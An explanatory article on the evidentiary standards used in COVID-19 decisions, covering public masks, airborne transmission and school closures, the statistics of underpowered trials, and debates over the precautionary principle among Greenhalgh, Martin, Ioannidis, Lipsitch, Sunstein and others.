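# Precaution and evidentiary standards in COVID-19 decisions: masks, airborne transmission and schools

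## What the dispute was about

COVID-19, a respiratory disease caused by the virus SARS-CoV-2, spread across the world in early 2020. Governments had to choose countermeasures within weeks, before anyone had studied most of them against the new virus. Through 2020 and 2021, scientists and officials disagreed about the evidentiary standard for those choices, meaning the kind and amount of evidence a government needs before it decides. Some argued that a government facing a serious threat should act before there is proof that a measure works. Others wanted good evidence, preferably from experiments, before a state asked millions of people to adopt a measure. Researchers between these two positions wanted to weigh every kind of evidence together and keep testing measures already in use.

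The disagreement was sharpest over masks for the public, airborne spread of the virus, and closing and reopening schools.

### Masks, air and schools

In early 2020, people in much of East Asia routinely wore masks in public. The World Health Organization (WHO) recommended them only for people with symptoms and for healthcare workers. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) at first advised the public against masks and then, in April 2020, recommended cloth face coverings.

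Part of the dispute was about what masks are for. A mask may protect its wearer, and it may also work as source control, reducing the amount of virus an infected wearer releases. The CDC's new advice relied on source control. *Face masks for the public during the covid-19 crisis* (Greenhalgh, Schmid and colleagues, 2020) reported that the agency told Americans they could spread the virus without feeling sick and that the cloth was there to protect other people. The distinction matters because a trial that counts infections only among mask wearers cannot measure any protection they give to others.

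The dispute about airborne transmission began with an older distinction in hospital medicine. Doctors called transmission "droplet" when large particles from a cough or sneeze landed on a person nearby, and "airborne" when someone inhaled small floating particles. Medical writers commonly drew the line at five microns (thousandths of a millimetre) in diameter and assumed that anything larger fell to the ground within about a metre and a half. Clive Beggs, in an expert report to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), found no basis in physics for that line. Water evaporates from exhaled particles so fast that those under about 100 microns shrink to roughly a third of their width before they can reach the floor, and most of the shrunken particles can float for minutes or hours. Only the few particles above 100 microns fall quickly to the ground. Earlier researchers had supposed that large droplets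 carried most of the virus, since particles under ten microns hold only about 1% of the exhaled fluid, but measurements on COVID-19 patients found most of the exhaled virus in particles smaller than five microns.

The WHO has since proposed dropping the cut-off. Its *Global technical consultation report on proposed terminology* (2024) defines airborne transmission as inhaling infectious particles at any distance, and "direct deposition" as particles landing on the mouth, nose or eyes.

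In 2020, the choice of precautions depended on whether COVID-19 was classified as spreading by droplets or through the air. If droplets carry the infection, then distance, handwashing and a loose surgical mask should stop most of it. If people catch it from shared air, ventilation matters, two metres may not be enough, and a nurse on a COVID-19 ward needs a respirator, a tightly fitted mask that filters small airborne particles (graded N95 in the United States and FFP2 or FFP3 in Europe). Respirators cost more than surgical masks, and hospitals must test the fit on each wearer. The decision lay largely with specialists in infection prevention and control (IPC), the hospital discipline whose committees write the rules on protective equipment.

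Most governments closed schools in the spring of 2020, partly because children spread influenza efficiently and might do the same with the new virus. But children seldom became seriously ill with COVID-19, and closure deprived them of lessons, meals and time with other children. Scientists disagreed about how much the virus spread in classrooms. People also disagreed about whether schools should stay closed until there was evidence that reopening was safe, or reopen unless there was evidence that closure helped.

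### What a randomized trial does

If people who choose to wear masks have fewer infections than people who do not, the masks may have worked. But the wearers may also avoid crowds, work from home or wash their hands more often, and the comparison cannot separate the effects of these habits from the effect of the masks. A randomized controlled trial (RCT) addresses this problem by assigning people or groups to the measure by chance. On average, this balances the groups' habits and all their other characteristics, including those that nobody thought to record. Any difference in outcomes is then due to the measure or to chance, and statisticians can calculate how likely chance alone would be to produce a difference at least that large.

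Evidence-based medicine is the movement that built a ranking of evidence on this advantage. *Miasmas, mental models and preventive public health* (Greenhalgh, 2021) traces it to a group of doctors in the early 1990s who wanted treatment decisions to follow from trial results. Physicians had previously relied on reasoning about how the body works and on accumulated cases. Trials and reviews that pool them rank highest, above studies that only observe what people do. *Arguments about face masks and Covid-19 reflect broader methodologic debates* (Pearce and Vandenbroucke, 2021) points out that, in practice, scoring systems such as GRADE raise an observational study's rating only in special cases, for example when the effect is huge.

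Past cases support the ranking. *SUPPORT Tools for evidence-informed health Policymaking (STP) 17* (Oxman, Lavis and colleagues, 2009) lists treatments that doctors used widely on the strength of plausible theory and observational studies until trials overturned them. They include corticosteroids for severe head injury and hormone replacement therapy to prevent heart disease. Public health has similar cases. From the 1980s the WHO promoted a scheme in which a health worker or relative watches tuberculosis patients swallow their pills. In 11 randomized trials, watched patients did no better than those who took the pills on their own, although it had seemed obvious that watching would help patients finish the course.

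Because of those failures, the movement distrusts mechanistic evidence, meaning evidence about how a measure works, such as filtration tests on mask fabric or the physics of exhaled particles. A real mechanism can still make no difference once people forget their masks or take them off to eat. But even a well-run trial, though sound for the people who took part, may be a poor guide to a different disease or a more frightened population. For some measures, such as school closure, officials may find it impractical or unethical to assign people at random.

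### Why "no significant effect" is not "no effect"

A trial can also be too small to answer its question. Suppose a measure prevents a quarter of infections, and 2% of people without it catch the disease during the study. If a researcher recruits 2,000 volunteers and assigns half of them to the measure, the expected result is 15 infections in that group and 20 in the other.

Researchers conventionally call a difference statistically significant when chance alone would produce one at least that large less than one time in twenty. The difference between twenty and fifteen infections falls well short of that standard. The estimated risk ratio (the risk with the measure divided by the risk without it) is 0.75, which is the true value. Its 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, runs from about 0.39 to 1.46, so the data are consistent with a measure that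 prevents most infections or one that increases them by almost half. If the researcher could run the same trial many times, only about one run in seven would produce a significant benefit, so statisticians call the trial underpowered. It would need nearly 11,000 people in each group to find the effect four times in five.

Medical journals contain real cases as extreme as this one. *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) describes a trial that compared two treatments for internal bleeding in 100 patients, although the investigators had calculated that they needed 1,800. The trial had a 5% chance of detecting the difference they cared about. They found no significant difference and declared the treatments equally effective. Trials of streptokinase, a drug that dissolves clots after a heart attack, were misread in the same way for years. Only five of 24 trials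 of it and similar drugs found a statistically significant effect, and doctors were slow to accept the treatment, which cut deaths by 22% when all the trials were pooled.

A non-significant result can still be informative. A trial large enough to give a confidence interval of 0.97 to 1.03 would be strong evidence that the measure has no worthwhile effect. How informative a result is depends on the width of the interval, as Oxman and colleagues stress, and on the smallest effect that would matter to the person deciding.

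When COVID-19 arrived, the trial evidence on masks was much more like the small trial than the huge one. Greenhalgh, Schmid and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of ten trials of masks against influenza, with a risk ratio of 0.78 and an interval from 0.51 to 1.20, so masks might have halved infections or raised them by a fifth. The researchers who pooled the trials concluded that the results did not support a substantial effect. That was accurate, but a minister or a journalist could easily take it to mean that masks do not work.

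In a policy decision, a false positive means adopting a measure that does not work or responding to a danger that is not real. A false negative means failing to adopt a measure that works or to respond to a real danger. The one-in-twenty convention limits false positives but not false negatives, which happen about six times in seven in the worked example. That bias may be right for a new drug with unknown side effects. Twenty-five years before the pandemic, Altman and Bland accepted it for new treatments but doubted that absence of evidence was a good enough reason for inaction in public health.

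The harm from each mistake also depends on how easily the decision can be reversed. Oxman and colleagues observe that rejecting a measure that works denies people something useful and slows the research that would have shown its value, while adopting one that doesn't work wastes money, may do harm, discourages further study, and is awkward for officials to reverse.

### The precautionary principle

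People who wanted early action on COVID-19 often appealed to the precautionary principle, a family of rules that share the idea that lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay action against a serious threat. The best-known wording is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992), in which governments agreed that where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", "lack of full scientific certainty shall ..." cost-effective measures to protect the environment.

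This rule removes only one excuse for delay, and only when the threat is grave and the remedy is cost-effective. It does not require a government to take any particular measure, and a government may still reject a measure as too expensive.

A stronger version of the precautionary principle dates from January 1998, when the Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN) convened 32 scientists, lawyers, officials and activists at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin. Their statement, published in SEHN's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), extends the principle to human health. It calls for precautionary measures whenever an activity raises threats of harm, even if science has not fully established cause and effect, and states that the activity's proponent, "rather than the public, should bear the burden of proof."

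The side with the burden of proof must produce evidence, and loses if it can't. When data are scarce, the choice of who carries the burden can therefore decide the outcome. With only a few trials of masks, for example, masks would be rejected if their advocates carried the burden and adopted if their opponents did. In March 2026 the UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommended where the burden should fall on questions of transmission. According to its *Module 3 Report ‘In Brief’ summary*, future guidance should treat all plausible routes of infection as possible until sufficient evidence proves otherwise.

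The Wingspread rule is easiest to apply to a company that wants to release a chemical. In a pandemic it is less clear who the proponent is, since closing a school and keeping it open both seem to be activities that might harm someone. Greenhalgh, Schmid and colleagues used a looser form of the principle when they argued for public masks in April 2020. They took their definition from Wikipedia and summarized it as sometimes acting without definitive evidence, "just in case".

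### The claim that demands for proof caused delay

Critics of evidence-based medicine went on to argue that demands for trial evidence had delayed measures that precaution favoured. Greenhalgh (2021) gives one of the fullest versions of this argument, crediting the insistence on trials of drugs and vaccines with saving many lives, but arguing that the same habits of mind led Western authorities to dismiss masks and airborne spread for most of 2020, with fatal consequences. In *Will COVID-19 be evidence-based medicine’s nemesis?* (2020), Greenhalgh had left it to later historians to judge whether adherence to evidence-based practice had helped or hindered the response.

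Two findings would support the claim: that officials cited a lack of trials when they declined to act, and that policy changed when the evidence did. Minutes and guidance written at the time are better evidence of officials' reasons than later accounts, in which people may choose the most respectable reason. An agency that was waiting for trials would be expected to keep its position until a trial or review was published, and to change it soon afterwards.

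The claim is wrong, or at least weaker, if something else explains the timing better. Suppose an agency advises against masks while hospitals are running out of them, then reverses its advice once factories catch up, with no new trial in between. The shortage would explain the reversal, and a demand for trials would not, whatever the agency said in public. Political resistance could also explain the timing if the advice changed after an election or the appointment of a new minister.

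Greenhalgh, Schmid and colleagues list four grounds on which various authors opposed public masks: limited evidence of benefit, people's failure to wear them properly, a false sense of security, and the needs of healthcare workers during a shortage. An official could hold all four at once. It is therefore useful to ask whether the decision would have been different if nobody had asked for trials, though an official's words alone are seldom enough to tell.

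The droplet doctrine is hard to separate from the demand for evidence. A committee that already believes in droplet spread may ask for strong proof of airborne spread but none for its own view. Its members will talk about missing evidence, but their prior belief decided which side had to supply it. Greenhalgh describes the main Western health agencies in roughly these terms, saying they assumed the droplet route without seeking proof of it. If that is right, a high evidentiary standard did delay action, but the agencies applied it unevenly, and applying it more evenly might have shortened the delay.

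The claim fits schools least well, because it assumes that precaution supported one policy and the demand for evidence supported the other. A cautious person could want schools shut for fear of the virus or open for fear of the damage from closure, and people on either side could ask the other for proof.

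## The case for acting before proof

In 2003 severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), caused by a coronavirus related to the one that causes COVID-19, reached Toronto. It infected 375 people in Ontario, 169 of them health workers, and killed 44. A public inquiry, the SARS Commission, investigated what had gone wrong. Its final report, *Spring of Fear* (2006), plainly states the precautionary position on epidemics.

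### The SARS Commission's principle

During the SARS outbreak, experts argued over whether the disease spread by droplets or through the air, as they later did with COVID-19. The SARS Commission declined to say who had been right. It reasoned that scientific doctrine changes and that hospitals should protect their staff on the principle that "reasonable steps to reduce risk should not await scientific certainty."

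The principle lowers the standard of evidence but still requires some. The Commission quoted Justice Horace Krever, who had led an earlier inquiry into Canada's blood supply. Krever thought that a government with "reasonable evidence of an impending threat to public health" should not demand proof of causation beyond a reasonable doubt, the standard for a criminal conviction, before acting. The steps it takes must also be reasonable, which leaves room to consider their cost. The Commission wanted Ontario to write the principle into its health and workplace-safety laws.

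The SARS Commission's main evidence was a comparison of two hospitals. On 7 March 2003, Scarborough Grace Hospital in Toronto received Ontario's first SARS patient and Vancouver General Hospital received British Columbia's. Staff in Vancouver met any undiagnosed respiratory illness with the highest level of precautions and relaxed them as they learned more. Vancouver contained the disease, while Toronto did not. But two hospitals are weak evidence for a general rule, and the Commission acknowledged that their circumstances differed. It also found that health workers in British Columbia had been warned about a mysterious new disease in China and Hong Kong, while those in Ontario had not, which may explain part of the difference.

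### Harm that multiplies

Norman, Bar-Yam and Taleb (2020) reached a similar conclusion from the mathematics of contagion in *Systemic risk of pandemic via novel pathogens*, published on 26 January. By then, China had restricted travel for tens of millions of people and doctors had found cases in many other countries.

The central idea is that epidemics have fat tails. A quantity has a fat tail when extreme values, though rare, are large enough to dominate the total. Human height doesn't have a fat tail, since nobody is ten times taller than average. But one epidemic can kill more people than hundreds of smaller outbreaks combined, because each case can cause more cases.

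If each infected person infects 2.5 others, one case leads to about 9,500 new cases in the tenth round of transmission. If the true figure is 2, the tenth round has about 1,000 cases, and if it is 3, about 59,000. An official who thinks 2 and 3 are equally likely should therefore expect the average, about 30,000 cases, which is three times the number at 2.5. Because cases multiply, uncertainty about the rate of spread is a reason to expect more harm. Acting early also matters, because a measure that lowers the figure from 2.5 to 2 from the first round prevents nearly nine in ten of the cases in the tenth.

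Norman and colleagues added that early estimates tend to be too low. A few superspreaders cause many of the infections, so a small early sample is likely to miss them and understate average transmission. Deaths also lag behind diagnoses. Both points are sound, but Norman and colleagues went too far in concluding that practically all the uncertainty pointed towards a worse problem. Doctors in a new epidemic find the severe cases first, and missing the mild ones makes the disease look deadlier than it is.

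A more radical part of the note concerns ruin, a loss from which there is no recovery. Humanity would almost certainly survive one event with a 1% chance of destroying it, but its chance of surviving a hundred such events is only about 37%, and of surviving five hundred, less than 1%. For risks like these, Norman and colleagues rejected ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which weighs average gains against average losses as if people could always recover. They argued that governments need a standing policy for new pathogens because a later one might end the species, though they did not predict that the new virus would. The argument from fat tails holds even if one considers extinction a remote prospect.

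Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020) later used this reasoning in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* to criticize what they called naive "evidence based" empiricism. If one extreme event can outweigh all earlier observations, a small record of past outbreaks is a poor guide to the next one, and so is any single-number forecast.

In January, Norman and colleagues asked governments to restrict movement before knowing the properties of the virus. They did not mention masks, and admitted that reduced mobility "will cost something". The burden of such measures is small only in comparison with that of an uncontrolled pandemic. The argument for taking them early is that the burden of a restriction grows far more slowly than the harm it may prevent, but this is less clear if the restriction lasts for months.

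### The argument for public masks

In both of these cases the doubt was mainly about the threat. Nobody questioned that respirators filter small particles or that people who never meet cannot infect each other. In April 2020 the threat was plain, but officials did not know whether masks for the public would reduce it.

Greenhalgh and colleagues argued in the *BMJ*, a British medical journal, on 9 April that policymakers should encourage masks anyway because "we have little to lose and potentially something to gain". They noted that COVID-19 had no known treatment or vaccine, nobody had immunity, deaths were rising steeply and hospitals were under strain. Lockdowns were also causing harm, and they listed isolation, lost income, interrupted medication and domestic violence among the dangers. Even a weak measure might help, since models suggested that a small cut in transmission could greatly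 reduce the demand for hospital beds and ventilators. The WHO had accepted similar reasoning for severe influenza pandemics, in which partial protection could have a major influence on spread.

The next premise is that masks cost little. Greenhalgh and colleagues described them as "simple, cheap, and potentially effective". They took the shortage of medical masks seriously but thought the answer was to manufacture more, not to deny masks to people who might benefit. In the meantime, they suggested, the public could wear washable cloth masks.

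The evidence that masks might work was mostly indirect. In laboratory experiments the virus survived for several hours in floating particles, and surgical masks seemed to block them. People could infect others up to two and a half days before they had symptoms, and perhaps half of all infections came from people at that stage. This is a strong argument against the WHO's advice at the time, which did not recommend masks for members of the public without symptoms. In Hong Kong, transmission fell after the public adopted masks and social distancing together, though the researchers could not separate the two effects. Greenhalgh and colleagues also cited a choir practice after which 45 of the 60 people present were known to have developed COVID-19, and two had died. They conceded that such stories are weak evidence but thought it unwise to ignore them.

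Randomized trials had not settled the question. The ten pooled influenza trials, with a risk ratio of 0.78, were inconclusive. A newer review of 31 studies, 12 of them randomized, found small reductions in infection that were not statistically significant, and concluded that the evidence was too weak to support widespread use of masks. Greenhalgh and colleagues replied that these trials had addressed other questions, a problem of external validity. In the only trial among the general public found by a review of mask types, participants wore their masks less than half the time. They were volunteers in an influenza study, and people afraid of dying in a pandemic might be much more careful.

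The gap between influenza trials and COVID-19 is a fair criticism of anyone who read the trials as proof that masks fail, but it weakens favourable results as much as unfavourable ones. The gap was widest for cloth masks, which Greenhalgh and colleagues expected most people to wear, because they knew of no trial of them among the public. In one trial among hospital staff, cloth masks did worse than both surgical masks and standard practice. Since standard practice usually included a surgical mask, that trial could not show whether cloth was better than nothing.

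The pooled result can still inform a decision. Someone who began with no opinion and took the ten trials at face value would conclude that there was about a seven in eight chance that masks reduced influenza by any amount. That probability is well above even odds, though well short of the usual scientific standard.

Greenhalgh and colleagues concluded that, "as with parachutes for jumping out of aeroplanes", it was time to act without waiting for randomized trials. The comparison is an old one in arguments about evidence-based medicine, since nobody needs a trial to learn that parachutes save lives. It suits masks badly because a parachute turns almost certain death into almost certain survival, an effect large enough to be obvious without a control group. If masks cut infections by a fifth, no one could tell just by watching. The analogy also implies more certainty than the argument needs,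 since the same article describes the effect of masks on transmission as contested. Masks and parachutes are alike, though, in that a person in danger cannot wait for the result of a trial.

### Whether precaution forbids everything

The best-known objection to this reasoning predates the pandemic. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein distinguished weak versions of the principle, such as the one in the Rio Declaration, from strong ones. He called the weak versions a truism, though a useful one against companies that demand unambiguous proof of harm. The strong version requires government to regulate whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost high.

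Sunstein objects that the strong version of the precautionary principle "leads in no direction at all". Every option carries some risk, including doing nothing, so a regulator who applied the principle consistently would have to reject them all. Strict testing of new drugs protects some patients from dangerous ones but keeps others from drugs that would have saved them. A ban on nuclear power may mean burning more coal. Even spending money may cause deaths, because poorer people die younger. Sunstein cites, without endorsing, an estimate of one death for every $7.25 million that regulation costs. He argues that people find the principle helpful only because they overlook some of the risks.

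The objection applies easily to a pandemic. Travel restrictions might stop a catastrophe, but they might also ruin livelihoods and separate patients from their doctors. If the public buys masks, the virus may spread more slowly, or nurses may run out of masks.

Defenders of precaution reply that Sunstein attacked a version few people hold. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, most formulations apply only to severe dangers, and past cases suggest that the risks of acting and of not acting are seldom equal. The restriction to severe dangers holds for the Rio Declaration but less so for the Wingspread statement, which covers any threat of harm to health or the environment, so the version Sunstein attacked does have some basis.

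The philosopher Daniel Steel offered a fuller reply in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*. He treats the principle as a template with three parts to specify: how serious the harm must be, how much evidence of it there must be, and what precaution should follow. These must be in proportion, which for Steel requires consistency and efficiency. Consistency means that the rule recommending a precaution must not also recommend against it. Efficiency means choosing the least costly of the precautions that the rule consistently supports.

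Steel uses climate change as an example. Suppose the rule is to prevent any scientifically plausible catastrophe. Unchecked warming could severely harm many millions of people, which counts as a catastrophe. An effective carbon tax would reduce world output by an estimated 1 to 3.5% by 2050, which does not count as one. The rule therefore supports the tax and gives no reason to oppose it, so it does not lead to paralysis.

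Public masks pass the same test fairly easily. A rule against plausible catastrophes would forbid them only if mask-wearing could plausibly cause a disaster on the scale of the epidemic, which discomfort and wasted money are not. The one serious risk in April 2020 was that hospitals would run short of medical masks, so the test favours cloth masks over surgical ones until factories can make enough. Long restrictions on movement pass less easily because they too might have catastrophic effects, especially on people with no savings. The rule could then recommend both imposing and lifting them.

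The answer depends largely on what counts as a catastrophe. A review of Steel's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews criticizes it for leaving the word vague and giving no way to compare a health catastrophe with an economic one. This hardly matters for masks, because the harms on the two sides differ so much in size, but it may decide the question for lockdowns.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner restricted the principle in a different way, in an article published in 2006. Gardiner started from maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, quotes the example. Option A will bring either $100 or a bullet, option B either $50 or a slap on the wrist, and nobody knows the odds. Most people would choose B. But maximin is a poor rule in general, since it can mean giving up a large and likely gain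 to avoid a slightly worse outcome that is very unlikely. Gardiner therefore confined it to cases that meet four conditions, three of which come from the political philosopher John Rawls:

- Decision-makers have no reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
- They care little about what they might gain beyond the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
- The options they would reject have unacceptable possible outcomes.
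- The threats are realistic, not merely imaginable.

Masks in April 2020 seem to meet all four of Gardiner's conditions. Officials had no firm probabilities, people would give up little by wearing masks, and an uncontrolled epidemic was both unacceptable and realistic. But maximin suits a precaution that removes the disaster, as option B removes the bullet, and masks could at best make the epidemic smaller. In the worst case, masks would be useless, and a country that adopted them would have the same epidemic plus the bother of wearing them. That is slightly worse than the epidemic alone, so a country applying maximin literally would not adopt masks. Other formal decision rules treat the case differently, but Gardiner's version cannot justify an easy remedy that may not work. It better fits the early measures that Norman and colleagues wanted, if those could have stopped the epidemic altogether,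 though they would probably fail the condition that people give up little.

Sunstein has moved some way towards Gardiner. In the 2024 article, Sunstein accepts that eliminating the worst case can be sensible when probabilities are unknown and little is lost by it, but objects that this advice is nearly trivial, since people should obviously pay a dollar to remove an unknown chance of catastrophe. The hard cases arise when caution requires large sacrifices. One of Sunstein's examples is a pandemic in which avoiding every worst case could mean ordering people to stay at home "today, tomorrow and the day after".

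### The premise that carries the weight

If that objection is right, the argument for masks was strong because wearing them would do little harm if they turned out not to work. The severity of the epidemic could not justify masks on its own, since it would support any proposed remedy, including a useless one. Indirect evidence was not enough on its own either. Officials also had indirect evidence for closing schools, because children spread influenza, but if closing them was a mistake, the harm would be serious.

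The more harm masks cause, the more likely they must be to work before officials should recommend them. Suppose, using invented numbers, that masks cause 1 unit of harm whether or not they work, and prevent 100 units if they do. Officials who want to minimize expected harm should then recommend masks if the chance that they work is better than one in a hundred, and even sceptics of the influenza trials would probably agree that it is. If masks cause 90 units of harm, the chance must be better than nine in ten, so the seven in eight suggested by the same trials is not enough.

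Greenhalgh and colleagues gave much less evidence that masks had few drawbacks than that they might help. They acknowledged the worry about a false sense of security, which opponents had drawn from the trials, but again answered that behaviour in an influenza study might not carry over to a pandemic. Yet the hypotheses they wanted researchers to test urgently included that people would wear masks properly "without abandoning other important anti-contagion measures". Their argument therefore depended mostly on a premise that they regarded as untested.

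They also proposed encouraging the public to change its behaviour and giving it the opportunity to do so. Advice that people may ignore burdens them less than a law with fines, so an argument strong enough to justify the advice may not justify the law.

Health researchers who favored masks answered the complaint about limited evidence by saying that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. The same applies to side effects, because nobody had shown whether masks would make people careless in a pandemic. Other health researchers soon made that point against them.

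## The case for requiring evidence first

The complaint about untested side effects is part of a broader position that a government should find out whether a measure is likely to do more good than harm before asking a whole population to bear it. The best-known early statement of that position was about measures far more burdensome than masks.

### Ioannidis and Lipsitch

John Ioannidis, a Stanford epidemiologist, had spent years criticizing weak medical research. In *A fiasco in the making* (Ioannidis 2020), an essay published by the health-news site STAT on 17 March 2020, he warned that governments were adopting drastic measures without knowing how many people had the virus. Most countries were testing mainly people with severe symptoms, and they might have been missing infections by a factor of three or 300. He therefore called the World Health Organization's reported death rate of 3.4%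 meaningless.

The best data came from the *Diamond Princess*, a quarantined cruise ship where everyone was tested. Seven of about 700 infected people died, or 1%, but most of those on board were elderly. Ioannidis adjusted for the ages of the US population and got a death rate of 0.125%. Because seven deaths are too few for a firm estimate and other unknowns remained, he widened this to a range of 0.05% to 1%. At the bottom of that range, he argued, COVID-19 would be less deadly than seasonal influenza, and a worldwide lockdown might be "totally irrational" because it could do more harm than the virus.

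Nobody knew how long a society could stay locked down without financial crisis or unrest. Even slowing the epidemic might backfire, because a measure that worked only modestly could leave hospitals overwhelmed for longer. Ioannidis wanted governments to test a random sample of the population at regular intervals. This is much easier than running a randomized trial, and a government can do it while its restrictions are in force.

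Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Harvard, replied in STAT the next day with *We know enough now to act decisively against Covid-19* (Lipsitch, 2020). He agreed that the data were poor but denied that the decision depended on them. The number of severe cases is the number of infections multiplied by the chance that an infection becomes severe. Nobody knew either figure, but the number of severe cases was already visible in Italy and Wuhan. At Wuhan's peak, so many people were critically ill that the same proportion of Americans would have filled every intensive care bed in the United States. Patients need those beds about three weeks after infection, so a government that waits for its hospitals to fill will face about three more weeks of rising demand whatever it does.

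Ioannidis had also estimated that the virus might cause about 10,000 American deaths, which would go unnoticed among deaths from influenza-like illness. The estimate assumed a death rate of 0.3% and infections in 1% of the population, but his essay gives no reason why the virus would stop at 1%. Lipsitch estimated that each case infected about two other people, so the virus would keep spreading until nearly half the population was immune. If half of Americans caught it, a death rate of 0.3% would mean about 500,000 deaths. Even 0.05% would mean more than 80,000, well above the 22,000 to 55,000 deaths that Ioannidis gave for that season's influenza. A new virus can be less deadly than influenza for each person infected and still kill more people, because nobody is immune to it. COVID-19 had killed 156,311 Americans by 4 August 2020, despite the restrictions, according to a CDC count cited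 in *Were Lockdowns Justified* (van Basshuysen and White, 2021).

The two epidemiologists spoke by phone before Lipsitch replied and found that they had more in common than Lipsitch had expected. Ioannidis later wrote that lockdown had been justified as an initial response, given how little anyone knew. Lipsitch accepted that it was hard to imagine intense distancing lasting months or years, and defended it as a way to buy time. Ioannidis's argument is therefore a weak reason to delay the first restrictions, when each round of infection doubled the number of cases, but a much stronger reason not to extend them without collecting data on whether their benefits still outweighed their harms.

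### Five arguments against urging masks

Masks were harder to argue against because they cost so little. Martin, Hanna and colleagues (2020), in *Science, society, and policy in the face of uncertainty*, nevertheless opposed policies that urged or required the public to wear them. They acknowledged that their case rested on uncertainty, not on evidence that masks failed or did harm. Three of them had circulated a draft in April 2020, and Greenhalgh (2020) answered it point by point in May, in *Face coverings for the public*, before the article appeared in August.

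Both sides invoked the precautionary principle. Greenhalgh took the draft to say that the principle properly warns against new measures whose harms are uncertain, and replied that it applies equally when serious harm is already happening and a measure might reduce it. Neither reading settles the matter, so the dispute depended on the five particular arguments.

Martin and colleagues started from much the same inconclusive trials that Greenhalgh and colleagues had discussed in April. They added that participants know whether they are wearing a mask, which makes them less likely to follow their instructions. Researchers had also recorded little about harms such as headaches and skin irritation, and Martin and colleagues argued that here too, a lack of evidence did not show that there was no harm.

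Greenhalgh answered that almost all the existing studies had tested whether a mask protects its wearer, whereas the argument for public masks rested on source control, which means protecting other people from the wearer. One or two household studies had examined whether a sick person's mask protects the family, but nobody had run a trial of source control in public places. Greenhalgh therefore considered the relevant trial evidence missing rather than weak, and turned to laboratory tests, outbreaks, comparisons between countries and mathematical models.

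The distinction is sound, but the other evidence was less solid than the reply suggested. New infections fell faster in the Czech Republic, which required masks from the start of distancing, than in Austria, which added them two weeks later, but Greenhalgh acknowledged that changes in Austria's testing might explain the difference. The reply also cited a model in which the epidemic stops growing if 60% of people wear masks that are 60% effective. Each infected person initially infects about 2.4 others. If masks only reduce what the wearer breathes out, that number falls by 36%, to about 1.5, and the epidemic still grows. The number falls below one only if masks protect the wearer equally well, which the trials had failed to establish.

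Even health workers struggle to put masks on and take them off correctly, and Martin and colleagues expected the public to do worse. People might touch their masks, wear them damp or drop them in the street. Advice on making masks also differed. One guide for the public suggested a T-shirt or bandana, while the WHO wanted at least three layers of cloth. Families with little time or money would find it hardest to make and wash cloth masks.

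In reply, Greenhalgh pointed out that a nurse's mask collects virus from patients, so handling it is dangerous, while a shopper's mask mostly collects the shopper's own, which an ordinary wash with soap destroys. The reply is convincing on contamination but less so on effectiveness, because it relied on laboratory tests of fabric and on the assumption that the virus spread mainly in droplets, which cloth catches most easily. A year later Greenhalgh criticized health agencies for making the same assumption.

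People who feel protected by a mask may stand closer together or wash their hands less, a habit known as risk compensation. Martin and colleagues reported mixed evidence for it. In one trial the mask wearers used less hand sanitizer, and in four others their hand hygiene was no different. Martin and colleagues suggested limiting masks to crowded or high-risk places, so that people would remember why they were wearing them. They also worried that masks would frighten people and isolate those who rely on lip-reading.

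Greenhalgh cited a newer review that found risk compensation to be rare, and studies showing that teenagers vaccinated against human papillomavirus, which is sexually transmitted, did not take more sexual risks. People taking drugs that prevent HIV infection may be an exception. In two surveys in Hong Kong, people who wore masks also reported more handwashing and distancing. The surveys are weak evidence, as Greenhalgh conceded, and people who choose to wear masks may be more cautious.

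Recommending cloth masks to the public could cause social harm. People disappointed with cloth masks might rush to buy the medical masks that hospitals needed. Neighbours might shame people who went without, and bus companies or shops might make masks compulsory even if the official advice was mild. Martin and colleagues were particularly concerned that employers would treat masks as permission to reopen unsafe workplaces, which would harm people who could not work from home.

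Greenhalgh repeated April's answer on shortages, which was that the public should use cloth masks and production should increase. Greenhalgh wrote that the warning about employers was speculation and that a long lockdown would also hurt the poor most.

Because masks change how people behave towards each other, Martin and colleagues thought that no one could foresee all the results of a mask rule, and that governments would find it hard to withdraw one. Greenhalgh, who had co-written one of the papers they cited on complex systems, replied that unpredictability is no reason to do nothing, and that governments could collect data and adjust as they went along.

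Greenhalgh often rejected the feared harms of masks because nobody had shown that they occurred, but had refused to count the lack of trials against the benefits. Martin and colleagues demanded good evidence of benefit while treating unproven harms as reasons for caution. The precautionary side has the stronger argument on voluntary advice, because people who find a mask useless or unpleasant can take it off. The objections carry more weight against mandates, which Martin and colleagues particularly targeted.

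Some advocates of evidence-based medicine thought the uncertainty about masks should have been resolved sooner. Jefferson and Heneghan (2020), in *Masking lack of evidence with politics*, counted six randomized trials of masks against respiratory infection by 2010, with 4,147 participants. Those trials had shown the need for larger ones, but researchers published only six more in the next decade, and none of the twelve took place during a pandemic. In July 2020 a register listed nine new trials of masks and respirators, but only two, in Denmark and Guinea-Bissau, would test whether masks protected the general public from infection.

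Jefferson and Heneghan also cited a calculation by Norway's Institute of Public Health. With infections as rare as they then were in Norway, 200,000 people would have to wear masks for a week to prevent one infection, even if masks cut the risk by 40%. If infections were a hundred times as common, 2,000 wearers would be enough, so the calculation is a good reason to tie mask rules to the local infection rate but a poor reason to reject them in general.

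### The duty of proof

In *How Government Leaders Violated Their Epistemic Duties During the SARS-CoV-2 Crisis*, the philosophers Brennan, Surprenant and Winsberg (2020) made a moral case for requiring evidence. They were writing in May about lockdowns, which governments enforced with fines and police. Their summary on the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians starts from the principle that freedom is the default in a liberal democracy. A government must justify restricting it, and "the greater the imposition, the stronger the justification needed." They argued that lockdowns placed enormous burdens on people, especially the very poor, and that the supporting models and data were too weak to meet any plausible standard.

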